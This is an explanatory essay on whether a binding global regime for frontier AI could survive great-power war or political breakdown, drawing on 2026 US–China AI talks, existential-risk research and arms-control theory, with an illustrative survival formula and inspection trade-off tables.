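# Could global AI regulation survive nuclear war or democratic breakdown?

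## What a global AI regime would need and what exists today

Global AI regulation would consist of binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) that the most important states accept, together with bodies to run, check and enforce those rules. Scholars of international relations call such an arrangement a regime. Many proposals for AI safety assume that states can agree on a global regime and keep it for decades. In that time, the regime might face a war between great powers, the states able to project military force worldwide, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. It might also face political breakdown in a state on which it depends. In a democracy, breakdown means the end of competitive elections or of legal limits on rulers, whether by coup or by gradual erosion. Some writers argue that either shock would bring fragmentation, in which common rules and bodies lapse or split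 into rival or purely national ones. They add that AI itself makes both shocks more likely. Whether they are right affects how much effort a global regime deserves and how to design one.

### The parts of a regime

A working regime needs rules, verification, enforcement, a permanent body, and domestic law through which each state carries out the rules.

The rules set out what states may do and what they must prevent. For example, a rule might forbid any company to train a model above a certain size until outsiders have tested the company's safeguards. To accept such a rule, a government must be able to commit its whole state and, harder still, its successors. An American president can make an executive agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and is a stronger commitment, though presidents have withdrawn from treaties too. Rules on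 AI would also become outdated quickly, so the parties would have to keep meeting to revise them, even when relations are poor.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. States can file declarations, admit inspectors or let instruments report from a site. All of these need a government that controls the sites and will let foreigners near them. For AI, the sites are mostly data centres, which hold trade secrets and sometimes military secrets.

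Enforcement is weaker between states than within them because no police force has authority over governments. Penalties have to come from other states, which can cut off trade, chips or finance but bear part of the cost themselves. The UN Security Council can order all member states to impose sanctions, but the United States, China and Russia, whose breaches would matter most, can each veto sanctions against themselves.

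A permanent body collects the declarations, employs the inspectors and keeps the technical standards up to date. Many proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Such a body needs annual funding and a host country that does not interfere with it. An AI agency would also need staff whom AI companies would pay far more.

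A global AI regime would depend more on domestic law than nuclear arms control does. Governments own the warheads that nuclear treaties limit, so they can comply by giving an order. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a state that has promised to restrain them needs a statute, a regulator that can interpret safety tests, courts that will uphold fines against very rich companies, and enough political support to keep these in place after the next election.

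### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Because those models change, a regime that regulated only one year's models would soon be regulating ordinary software.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. It interests regulators because it is physical. Anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Very few firms can manufacture those chips, and the most important of them, TSMC, does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. Lawmakers can also set legal thresholds based on the amount of compute used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

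A data centre's location is an unreliable guide to who is using its chips, because a company can rent chips in another country over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres as well as chips sold to China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A global regime would also need to know who is using a data centre as well as where it is.

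### What would fail first

In a war between great powers, verification would probably fail first. Inspectors need visas, flights and the host's protection. A government at war has a strong reason to keep outsiders away from data centres its armed forces are using, since whatever an inspector learns might reach the enemy. On-site instruments send data only while the host leaves them connected.

Enforcement between the belligerents would end at nearly the same time. States at war have usually cut most trade with each other already, so threatening sanctions would have little effect. The permanent body might keep its staff and budget in a neutral city but have no access to the most important sites. Domestic law could last longest, because courts and regulators away from the fighting would keep working, but a wartime government would probably exempt its own military projects, which are the ones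 its enemy fears. The rules might stay formally in force throughout.

Nuclear war could destroy governments, power grids and data centres at the same time, which would eliminate the means of regulating frontier AI and much of the means of building it.

Political breakdown weakens domestic law first. A ruler no longer constrained by the courts can dismiss the head of the AI regulator, cut its budget, or grant a favoured company an exemption that no judge will review. This may be hard to see from abroad at first, because the state's diplomats still attend meetings and inspectors still get visas. Under international law, the state also remains bound by its treaties whoever governs it. Verification suffers later, when the state starts making false declarations and officials who might have reported a breach are afraid to. A civil war or sudden collapse would do more damage, since there might be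 nobody with the authority to admit an inspector, or even to say who controls a given data centre.

The same could happen in a state that was never a democracy. A succession struggle in Beijing could undo China's part of a global AI regime, much as a constitutional crisis in Washington could undo the American part.

### Binding rules today

As of early December 2026, no binding global regime for frontier AI exists. Individual states and one region have binding rules, and there is also a treaty of limited reach and much discussion.

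The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU market, wherever the company is based, but it does not bind governments outside the EU. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is legally binding on states that ratify it, but it does not cover activities that protect national security, and China took no part in negotiating it.

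American export controls probably constrain frontier AI more than either of these. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. The controls bind sellers, but they are one state's measure against a rival. China has not accepted them and is trying to build its own chips in response, so they are closer to fragmentation than to a common regime.

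### Talks at the United Nations and beyond

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution requires the summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or send inspectors, and both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

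China, by contrast, values the UN's central role and wants a fair global system of AI governance, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in late September (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In November, when a journalist asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that states should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

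President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed global regulation of "superintelligence" (Moneycontrol World Desk, 2026, *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin*). So the two leading AI powers disagree about where rules should come from, and one of them rejects global rules outright. China may be giving up little by supporting the UN while the United States is certain to refuse. A text that bound Chinese developers would be a better test of that support.

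Governments have come closer to drafting global AI rules for weapons than for any other use. On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The decision followed 13 years of discussion and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even strong rules would cover the use of AI in weapons but not the training of frontier models.

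Britain has a broader proposal but has hardly begun work on it. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would be a first step towards verification. But Business Quarter (December 2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so the compact would start without a British statute designed to carry it out.

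### The US–China dialogue

The talks with the most direct bearing on frontier AI are between the United States and China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start them. Former American officials told Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

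The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Treasury Secretary has been the main public voice on the American side. Trade talks are already held regularly and have the leaders' attention, but an AI dialogue within them could lapse if they broke down. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report.

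That summit produced the most concrete commitments so far. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists AI seventh. Under that item, the two sides establish an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November 2026, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

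*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the White House text alongside the Chinese one, and the two are almost identical. In the White House text, the next exchange is to happen "by" November, and AI is called "Super Intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is small, but there is no joint text to settle it.

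Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Such a channel depends on these details. If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital network, an official in Beijing would need to know whether the event counted as an incident, whom to call, and how much to admit.

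It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes still described the round as due on 17 November. The leaders met two days later, and China's official accounts of their meeting do not mention a session of the dialogue. The officials may have met alongside the summit or later in the month, or postponed the round.

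### The Shenzhen statement on military AI

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November produced an outcome on AI, though the two governments describe it differently. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne quotes both statements. The first would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second would allow software to do everything after a general ordered the attack.

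The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Neither this report nor *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer Xinhua report in Chinese, mentions military use. According to the longer report, Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. Both reports include an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could later give the AI talks a firmer place in it.

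The public evidence for an agreement on military AI is therefore mainly one American official's spoken summary. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by the end of the month neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The claim still has some value, because Xi's formula is compatible with Bessent's and either side would find a public claim of this kind awkward to disown.

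The newer understanding still compares poorly with the last one. In November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans and not AI would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called this a first for the two powers, and it came after months of reported Chinese reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all. A decision to launch a nuclear weapon is rare and easy to identify, but "military decisions" number in the thousands every day in any war. Even a willing state could not easily prove that a person had been involved in each one.

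Nuclear arms control, the older kind, has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had already expired when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms that same week. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the talks as possibly a turning point and possibly "a quickly forgotten photo op".

### Confidence-building, not arms control

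*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), published on the security website War on the Rocks two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, classifies the US–China dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand and communicate with each other, and so may lower the risk that a war starts by accident or misunderstanding. Lonergan argues that the dialogue and channel are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no mechanism for verification or enforcement.

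The classification changes what would count as success. An arms control agreement fails if a party secretly builds what it promised not to build, but a confidence-building measure can succeed while both sides build as fast as they can, as long as officials answer each other's calls when something goes wrong. Lonergan sees motives for both building and communicating, because the two countries treat AI as central to their rivalry but share a worry about how it might affect decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. China's government also worries that AI could threaten the security of the regime and the Communist Party.

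Lonergan wrote before Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, but her description fits it too. Of the five parts of a regime, the US–China steps supply at most a loosely worded rule. They also promise an open line between the two governments, which every other part would need. The steps are voluntary, so either leader could abandon them without the notice that a treaty's withdrawal clause would require. They depend heavily on the two leaders continuing to meet, and AsiaOne lists the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December as their next opportunity.

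## The case that war or political breakdown would defeat a global regime

Either leader could end the US–China talks of 2026 by decision. A binding regime would be harder to abandon, but it would have to last far longer, through whatever wars and political upheavals came in the meantime. The argument that it would not last has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A global regime must last as long as the danger from frontier AI does, which may be decades.
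2. Over that time, there is a substantial chance of a great-power war or of political breakdown in a state the regime depends on.
3. Either shock would probably end the regime.
4. AI itself makes both shocks more likely.
5. A plan for AI safety that rests on a global regime is therefore fragile.

The premises come from different writers, most of them concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential). None of the writers discussed below makes the whole argument, and several nonetheless recommend international control of AI.

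### How long a regime would have to last

The most ambitious proposals need the most durable regimes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement to postpone superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues expect the delay to last "potentially decades". The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

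*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims first to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Its next phase would build international institutions so that the controls "do not collapse under geopolitical rivalries". In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors proposed a shorter delay. Thomas Larsen, one of the six, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they want the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

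Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO, but leaves its total duration open. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely proceed. Such conditions have little precedent. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty.

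A fixed period does not shorten the time the regime may need to last, however. If frontier AI is still unsafe when the period ends, the parties have to agree to keep the limits, and each renewal gives a hostile or distracted government a chance to refuse. Finke also warns that an expiry date might become a focus for lobbying.

The plans also depend on very few governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would gain more time, but they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, losing either the United States or China would quickly defeat the regime's purpose, even if every other member stayed.

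### War as an existential risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord separates existential risks, such as an asteroid strike, from existential risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely or leave people less able to respond to one. Great-power war is a standard example of a risk factor. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord guessed that ruling out great-power war for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk at one in six, and a tenth of that is about one in 60.

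That estimate is a personal judgement. Ord attributed the tenth to the current threat of great-power war and suggested the Cold War as a possible "cold example", so the figure includes risk from tension that never turns into fighting. He also pointed out that risk factors overlap. His tenth for war cannot be added to a similar figure for democratic breakdown, since removing one factor might remove part of the other. He was also wary of the concept of risk factors, because people can use it to present almost any cause they already favour as work on existential risk.

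In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), Stephen Clare, then a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, built a rough numerical model of three ways great-power conflict could contribute to a catastrophe. Tension could hamper cooperation against other dangers and speed up work on new weapons. A war could cause the catastrophe directly, or it could leave the world too weak to survive a second disaster. Clare put the total risk at 1% to 2% by 2100, with more than 99% of it coming from weapons that nobody has invented yet.

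The model is of limited help with AI regimes because Clare left out the effect of tension on cooperation. He was too uncertain about the size of this effect to quantify it, and was also unsure of its direction. He suggested that a divided world might handle some dangers better because its governments would be less likely to all make the same mistake. His later profile, 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%, a 40-fold range.

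Neither Ord nor Clare estimated how often a war would destroy an international agreement. Their work supports the view that war and the fear of war make other dangers harder to manage. That is a weaker claim than the premise that war would probably end a regime.

### Why rivalry would strain a regime

The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes a mechanism for that premise in *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, where he calls security competition between great powers "among the hardest dynamics to govern". No higher authority can enforce a bargain between them, so each must allow for the other breaking it and resorting to force. When one state arms itself for safety, its rival feels less safe and arms too.

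Dafoe uses a simple game to show how much danger rational leaders might accept. Two rivals compete for a prize by raising the risk until one gives up. If both understand the game, the standard result is that each bids on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. If a leader believes that winning the race for advanced AI would be as great an improvement on the present as the present is on nuclear war, that leader should be willing to run up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe calls this a starting model and thinks real races could go worse, since leaders may be overconfident, misjudge a rival's actions, or care about winning for its own sake.

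The temptation to leave a regime may also last longer with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Once a state can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability), further warheads add little. Dafoe notes that the 300th is worth much less than the early ones. Every improvement in AI might bring a further advantage, so a state that kept to the rules could never be confident that its AI was good enough. AI also has far more civilian value than nuclear technology, and its safe uses are harder to separate from its dangerous ones. More countries can work on it, its risks are harder to see, and inspectors would find it harder to check.

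War would remove much of the reason to comply with a global AI agreement. Finke deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that no party could remotely halt another's AI development. Great powers would therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke thinks a good reputation is especially valuable while states still gain from trading with each other, and states at war seldom do.

Dafoe sees great-power rivalry as a main reason to want a global regime, even though it makes one hard to keep. Building global institutions strong enough to govern powerful AI would be "a historically unparalleled challenge", Dafoe writes, but avoiding the worst risks of great-power competition may require it. The chapter describes cooperative ways out of the race, including impartial bodies that verify compliance and rule on breaches. It also warns that a political remedy for rivalry could concentrate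 too much power, at the extreme in a global totalitarian state.

### Damage from within

Breakdown inside a state gets less attention in this literature than war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, come closest to explaining how AI could contribute to it. They argue that the AI systems that choose what people see on social media may increase polarisation and leave the public less informed. Elected representatives then become less willing to compromise, and laws against serious dangers become harder to pass. People also lose trust in democratic institutions, which makes those institutions less able to respond.

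Even without a coup, a deadlocked legislature could damage a global regime by failing to pass the domestic laws the regime relied on, or to update them as the technology changed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that an AI arms race could hinder international coordination and divert attention and money from other dangers.

They present all this as a hypothesis, without probabilities, and deliberately say little about AI's benefits, which might include better tools for coordinating a response to danger. They tentatively rank AI's effects on relations between states as the most important topic for future research, because tension between states could worsen five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They rank states' use of AI to watch their own citizens lower, because in their scheme it leads only to stable repressive government. That ranking may be too low for judging whether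 a global regime would survive, because a repressive government in Washington would matter to the other parties even if it threatened nobody's survival.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), a philosophy paper, describes how such harms could build up. Under its "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's imagined 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs with separate technical standards. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Governments struggling with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

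In this story fragmentation comes well before the war. A regime might already have lost its common standards and its members' trust when the shock arrived, so a fairly small shock could end it. But the scenario is a thought experiment and shows only that this sequence is conceivable. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's societies are far more interconnected. The argument about regimes does not depend on that reply, because a shock much smaller than the collapse of civilisation could end an AI regime.

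Kasirzadeh's policy advice is also more hopeful than the scenario. It combines central international oversight of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear proliferation, with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors for damage and share their findings.

### A formula for survival

A simple formula puts the premises together. It uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let w be the hazard rate of great-power war and d that of political breakdown in a state the regime depends on. Let a be the chance that a war, if one came, would end the regime, and b the chance that a breakdown would. The chance that the regime lasts T years is then

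exp(−(w·a + d·b)·T)

where exp is the exponential function. The product w·a is the yearly chance that a war both happens and ends the regime, and d·b is the same for breakdown. Each year removes the same small fraction of the regime's remaining chance of survival, like compound interest in reverse.

As an illustration, suppose that w is 0.5% a year, close to the rate implied by Clare's guess of a 35% chance of serious, direct great-power conflict by 2100. Suppose also that a is 0.8, d is 1.5% a year and b is 0.3. War would then end the regime at a rate of 0.4% a year and breakdown at 0.45%, or 0.85% together. Over 20 years this adds up to 0.17, so the regime's chance of lasting that long would be exp(−0.17), or about 84%.

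If AI tripled both hazard rates, that chance would fall to about 60%. But a regime might reduce rivalry between its members. Scher and colleagues expect that halting the race to superintelligence would reduce the risks of both geopolitical destabilisation and loss of control over AI. If the regime halved w and AI had no effect on either rate, its chance of lasting 20 years would rise to about 88%. Both effects could occur together.

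| Assumption | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 92% | 84% | 65% |
| AI triples both hazard rates | 77% | 60% | 28% |
| The regime halves the hazard rate of war | 94% | 88% | 72% |
| AI triples both rates, and the regime then halves that of war | 82% | 68% | 38% |

With these numbers, the argument is a minor objection to a plan that needs ten years and a serious one to a plan that needs fifty. Even if peace between the great powers reduced w to zero, the regime would have only a 91% chance of lasting 20 years, because the threat of breakdown, which is slightly greater than that of war in this example, would remain.

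The chances a and b matter as much as the hazard rates they multiply, so halving a has the same effect as halving w. If b were 0.8 instead of 0.3, making a breakdown as likely as a war to end the regime, the 20-year figure would drop from 84% to 73%, nearly as far as if AI had doubled both hazard rates. Someone who accepts that wars and breakdowns are likely can therefore still reject the conclusion if agreements often survive them. The history of arms control is the best evidence on whether they do.

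The number of states the regime needs also matters. If it needed both the United States and China, and each had a 1.5% yearly chance of breakdown, d would be about 3% and the 20-year figure about 77%.

### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that the hazard rates are constant and independent, and neither assumption is realistic. The danger of war rises in a crisis and falls afterwards, and the danger of breakdown may grow for years if damage accumulates as Kasirzadeh describes. If both rates rose steadily to three times their starting values over 20 years, the regime would have about a 71% chance of lasting that long, and most of the danger would come in the second decade.

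War and breakdown can also cause each other. A lost war may bring down a government, and a government in trouble at home may take greater risks abroad. If the two shocks tend to happen together, the formula slightly overstates the risk to the regime, because breakdown cannot end a regime that war has already ended. But if each shock makes the other more likely, both hazard rates should be higher.

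The formula leaves out other causes of failure. A government could withdraw in peacetime for ordinary political reasons, or AI could develop in ways the rules don't cover. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI or in how it is developed could make their agreement less effective. The formula also treats the end of a regime as complete and permanent, but inspections might stop during a war and resume afterward. If a nuclear war also destroyed the chip industry, the regime's failure would matter less than most of the war's other damage.

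### Forming a regime and keeping it

A fragile regime could still be feasible, and it may be worth having. Even if both hazard rates were tripled, a regime planned for 20 years would last nearly 16 years on average. Their value would depend on how people used them. Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. If researchers learned in year 12 how to build it safely, a collapse in year 15 would do much less harm.

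A sudden collapse could also leave the world worse off than a slow failure. Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could prepare beforehand for a larger effort. If war ended the agreement, governments would have a strong motive to use whatever chips and research their companies had ready.

Keeping a regime is a separate problem from forming one. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Suppose, again for illustration, that states have a 10% chance of forming such a regime. If it then had an 84% chance of surviving for 20 years, the chance that states would both form it and keep it that long would be about 8%. Making the regime indestructible would raise this only to 10%, while doubling the chance of forming it would raise it to about 17%. In general, doubling the chance of formation helps more than perfect durability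 whenever the regime would already have a better than even chance of surviving, though it may be much harder to do.

The two problems are connected because states decide whether to join partly by looking at how they could leave. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out, since their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Such a clause might persuade a cautious government to sign, but it would also let that government leave lawfully within months if relations with a rival turned hostile. Finke thinks that without the clause, a party that had changed its mind would be more likely to violate the agreement, and the others might not find out for some time.

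## The case that rival states can regulate AI despite the danger of war

Hostility is the usual reason governments agree to limit the weapons they might use against each other, though it also gives them reasons to leave such agreements. Friendly states seldom need them. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, but neither asks to count the other's warheads. Dafoe uses the same logic to argue for a global AI regime despite great-power rivalry.

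### Arms control between enemies

The economist Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that war is not a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Two enemies would both lose from a war that neither intended, so they have something to bargain over even while they prepare to fight. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply this reasoning to military AI. They concede that it may be too early for limits, because governments are still working out what they want from AI, and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime.

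Rivals can also sign the same agreement for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state may want fewer weapons, forces that give neither side a reason to strike first, or limits that hold back its rival more than itself. Maurer argues that each aim can reduce the chance of war, and that governments have often pursued several at once. A cap on AI training might appeal to a Chinese government that was behind and wanted to keep the gap from growing, and to an American one that feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

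An analysis published by War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that even domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can help states reach agreement. States that are unsure how a rival will behave may hedge with a lightly monitored deal, or take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification. Her argument is about how agreements begin, and later upheaval could still end them.

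*The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, compares an agreement on superintelligence to a military alliance between former enemies who face a common threat. Aaron Scher of MIRI gave a reason for the comparison in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, he argued, but a state that built a superintelligence it could not control would also destroy itself. A leader who believed this would have little reason to cheat. But since the political will for a halt does not yet exist, an agreement would probably have to work between governments that still saw something to gain by cheating.

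### The trade-off between transparency and security

If both sides gain from limiting arms, they should do it often. Yet in 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries, about 2.2% of its output, and agreements limited little of that spending. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it. With enough inspections, the rival would spot cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat or the distrust between the two sides.

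Real inspections reveal more than that. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns the layout of the base. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and attack, or to build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the inspected state would gain 60 points by secretly breaking a deal if it escaped detection, and lose 40 if it were caught. Cheating would then benefit the state on average unless inspectors would catch it at least 60% of the time.

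Suppose also that keeping the deal is worth 50 points to the inspecting state. Breaking it would be worth 20 points if inspections had taught that state nothing. Better inspections also reveal more about the other side's defences, so each percentage point of detection adds 0.4 points to the value of breaking the deal. At 75% detection, breaking the deal would be worth as much as keeping it, so any level of monitoring between 60% and 75% satisfies both sides. If each percentage point added 0.6 points instead, the highest safe level would be 50%, which is below the 60% minimum, and no deal would be possible.

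| Gain from undetected cheating | Military value of each point of detection | Lowest level that deters cheating | Highest level that is safe | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.4 | 60% | 75% | 60–75% |
| 60 | 0.6 | 60% | 50% | None |
| 30 | 0.6 | 43% | 50% | 43–50% |
| 160 | 0.4 | 80% | 75% | None |

The danger of war could leave no level of inspection that is both strict enough to deter cheating and safe enough for states to accept. A secret lead in AI is more valuable to a state that expects to fight soon, which makes cheating more tempting. Inspections also become riskier to allow, because knowing where the enemy keeps its chips is more useful when war is near. A deal that worked in calm years might therefore stop working in a crisis, even if the inspectors did exactly the same job.

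Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he lived in them, and the office that concealed weapons work also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

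The recordings are unusually direct evidence of a dictator's motives, but it is less certain that the trade-off explains most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman see the same trade-off in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War, while other scholars blame domestic politics for many of those failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal only because the trade-off usually rules out inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them.

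Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted the inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies. Better satellites and sensors let a state watch its rival from outside. Open societies should also find it easier to reach agreements with each other, because outsiders can learn much about them without inspections. China is much less open than the United States, so an AI agreement between them would probably lack that advantage.

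### Technologies with military and civilian uses

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by their distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and their integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use them.

Civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish from military ones, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors therefore need close access. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants, but did not mention any risk to the rest of the country's defences.

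Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". States would need intrusive inspections to limit these technologies, but inspectors would learn more than states can safely reveal. Arms control agreements have covered almost none of the technologies in this zone, which include cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons.

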